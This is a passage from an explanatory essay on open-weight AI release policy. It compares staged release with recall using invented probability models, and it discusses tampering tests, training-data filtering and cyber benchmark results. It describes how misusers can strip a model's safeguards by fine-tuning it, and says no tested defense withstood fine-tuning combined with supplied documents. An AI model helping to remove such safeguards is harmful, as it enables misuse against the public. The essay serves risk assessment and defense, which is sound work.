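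The chance of discovering a hazard during a stage depends on how long the stage lasts. If a hazard would take T days on average to come to light, and the chance of discovery is the same every day, the probability of finding it within t days is

1 − e^(−t/T)

If a hazard takes testers an average of 60 days to find (an invented figure), they have an 18% chance of finding it in a twelve-day stage, and the stage would have to last about 42 days to give them a 50% chance. The formula shows why twelve days may be enough for obvious problems but too few for subtle ones. More testers, or more varied ones, would shorten T.

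Some hazards may never appear in a hosted stage, however long it lasts. A criminal who knows that the weights will be public in twelve days has little reason to try an attack on servers that keep records. Dangers that depend on removing the safeguards won't appear either, unless the developer removes the safeguards itself.

### Safeguards that have to come before release

Before publishing weights, a developer can run a tampering test, in which staff fine-tune the model on harmful material or otherwise alter it as a misuser would, then measure how dangerous it has become. The test should assume a skilled attacker, because one expert can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else.

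Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release, OpenAI's gpt-oss. According to the summary in Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical biology relevant to weapons. Other open models did about as well, which presumably made the added risk look small, and OpenAI released the model.

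A tampering test can't rule out danger, because somebody may later find a better attack. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is more durable than adding defenses later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They first searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, or 8% to 9% of the data. In the milder version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

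The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics but did as well as before on unrelated ones. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. But no defense in the study withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and gave it the relevant documents.

These were small models, and the questions tested harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, so the result may not hold for a leading model. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work best for whole scientific fields, and that one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss failed. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from the closely related skills that defenders need.

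Kimi K3.1 Pro is a practical test of that question. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data and, for comparison, also trained a version that kept it. Constantin reports the results of Moonshot's own test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
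| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many as its predecessor. One likely reason is that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the cuts could not remove anything K3 already knew. General practice at programming probably also improved the model's hacking. Attackers could already use DeepSeek's model, which scored higher, so on this measure the release added little to what they could do. Without the cuts, the release would have given them a better model than DeepSeek's.

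### Staging and recall in numbers

Suppose that 10 of every 100 releases hide a serious hazard and that staging stops half of them. A developer that relies on recall publishes all 10. If each recall comes late and cuts misuse by 4.5%, as in the earlier example of determined misusers, recall prevents 4.5% of the harm from these releases, while staging prevents 50%, about 11 times as much.

More generally, let p be the share of hazards that staging catches and R the share of misuse that a recall prevents. Staging does better whenever p is greater than R. A developer can also do both, and the share of harm prevented is then

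p + (1 − p)R

The table applies this to several cases. All the numbers are invented, and they assume that every hazard does equal harm.

| Policy | Harm prevented, out of 10 hazardous releases |
|---|---|
| Late recall that cuts misuse by 4.5% | 0.45 |
| Very fast recall that cuts misuse by 40% | 4 |
| Staging that catches half of the hazards | 5 |
| The same staging, with late recalls of the hazards it misses | 5.2 |
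| Twelve-day stage that catches 18% | 1.8 |
| Staging that catches half, but rivals undo 80% of the benefit | 1 |

The 80% in the last row is realistic for a leading model. If misuse would have been spread evenly over two years and a rival publishes an equivalent after five months, withholding the model prevents only about a fifth of the harm. Even then, staging does better than a late recall. Leaks and rivals would have to undo 91% of staging's benefit to make the two equal.

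A very fast recall is nearly as effective as a staged release, but a developer can rarely count on one. The developer has to discover the hazard within hours or days of release, and a short stage of hosted access would also have revealed most hazards that are that easy to find.

The table leaves out the harm caused by delays. Staging delays all 100 releases, 90 of which are harmless, while recalls affect only the dangerous ones. With these numbers, staging is worthwhile if one hazardous release does more harm than about 22 delays. If only one release in 1,000 were hazardous, that release would have to do more harm than about 2,200 delays for staging to be worthwhile. A long staged release therefore makes sense for the most capable models but would be wasteful for a small model that is years behind them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly recommends the most intensive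 testing for models that exceed the best closed ones and only light checks for those well below them.

### Objections to staging

Critics of staged release point out that secrets get out, as Meta's first LLaMA models did at the gated download step, when many people already had the files. That leak is a good reason to skip the step or keep the group very small, and to learn as much as possible from hosted access first. Someone could still steal weights from a developer's servers, but that is much harder than passing on a file.

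A second objection is that staging misses hazards that appear only when huge numbers of people use a model in ways nobody planned. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) accepts that a staged release may not reveal every use. It proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, to bring in a wider range of testers. The board would also protect testers who might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

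Unequal access is a problem even if the testing works. Anthropic's first partners for Mythos Preview included some of the world's richest companies, while a small hospital or a volunteer programmer had to wait for others to fix the flaws. Many of the benefits should spread because these companies maintain software that billions of people use, but Anthropic still chose the partners. A staged release can also stay restricted permanently. Seven months is a long time in AI, and Anthropic has continued to limit newer Mythos models to vetted organizations.

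Supporters of open release also argue that outsiders need the weights to find problems that the developer missed or would rather not report. Speakers of less common languages may also need the weights to adapt a model that its developer has no commercial reason to improve for them. These are strong arguments for releasing most models eventually, but weaker ones against waiting a few weeks or months, since most of the benefits would remain.

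Some people doubt that the danger justifies delaying release at all. In August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with leading hacking skills would probably make cyberattacks considerably worse. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* replied that the alarm might exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to achieve the most serious kind of exploit. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it stands to gain from such warnings. But the reply relies on tests of K3, a weaker model that scored 32.2% at writing exploits, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3.

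A better argument is that an equivalent model is already available, and this applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro. But if every developer relies on this argument, each can release a model slightly more dangerous than the last and truthfully say that it adds little risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore advises developers to periodically review the combined effect of successive releases, as well as the risk each one adds.
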